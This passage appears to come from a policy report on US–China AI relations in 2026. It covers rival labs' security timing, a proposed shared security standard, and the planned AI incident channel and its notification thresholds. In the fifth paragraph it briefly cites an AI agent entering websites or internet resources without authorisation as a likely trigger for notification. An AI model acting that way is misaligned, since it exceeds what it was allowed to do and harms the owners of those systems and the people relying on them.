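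Timing may matter as much as the choice of measure. A rival that puts the danger at 70 per cent might launch missiles just because they will be less effective next year, while one that puts it at 17 per cent is unlikely to. A leader that intends to harden its laboratories would therefore do better to start before they contain anything that would frighten a rival, and to explain what it is doing.

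Brundage thinks the United States and China could agree on a minimum level of security for the five or ten most capable projects, because neither wants terrorists or smaller states to steal the models. He compares this to nuclear command systems, which each power would generally prefer the other to keep secure. This would make protection look more normal, because a laboratory that improved its security to the common standard would be complying with the agreement, and only measures well beyond the standard would call for an explanation. But each side would have to give up some opportunities for espionage, which is currently its main way of learning how close the other is.

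### The US–China dialogue in its first months

TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "protocol", particularly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. At their Washington summit in September, Trump and Xi added a channel for AI incidents and planned the next round of talks for November. According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the White House announcement did not specify when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it, or what information the two countries would share.

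The governments did not fully settle the subject of the dialogue either. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, as Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports. If officials call all AI "super intelligence", the term can no longer serve as a red line, because an intercepted message about a Chinese "SI programme" might refer to a weapon or a translation app.

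In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said one likely trigger for a notification through the channel would be an AI agent entering websites or other internet resources in either country without authorisation. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report such incidents, and then agree on how serious one must be before they told each other. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, said both leaders should hear quickly about anything affecting nuclear command systems.

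An agreed threshold of this kind would be valuable because it would give a government some warning that an intrusion might be an accident. But it would only determine when one government should call another. The leading state would have no duty to report that its newest model had begun to do most of its research, since nothing would have gone wrong. A trailing state could therefore receive prompt notice of every accident in the leader's laboratories without learning about the advance it feared.

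By 11 November the two countries were still working out the arrangements. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Bessent said they were setting up a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents, and he expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. That exchange could eventually do more than the channel to clarify a threshold. If both sides used the same tests, officials would at least know what the other side meant by a dangerous score, even if they doubted the results.

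Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, shortly after Washington had tightened its restrictions on AI chips. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, the Chinese account of the meeting promised greater cooperation on AI and an action plan for "strategic stability", but the leaders announced no major breakthrough. They expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a panel covered by VOA that the September results might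 already be close to the most the relationship could bear. He thinks China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, so it has little reason to accept limits now.
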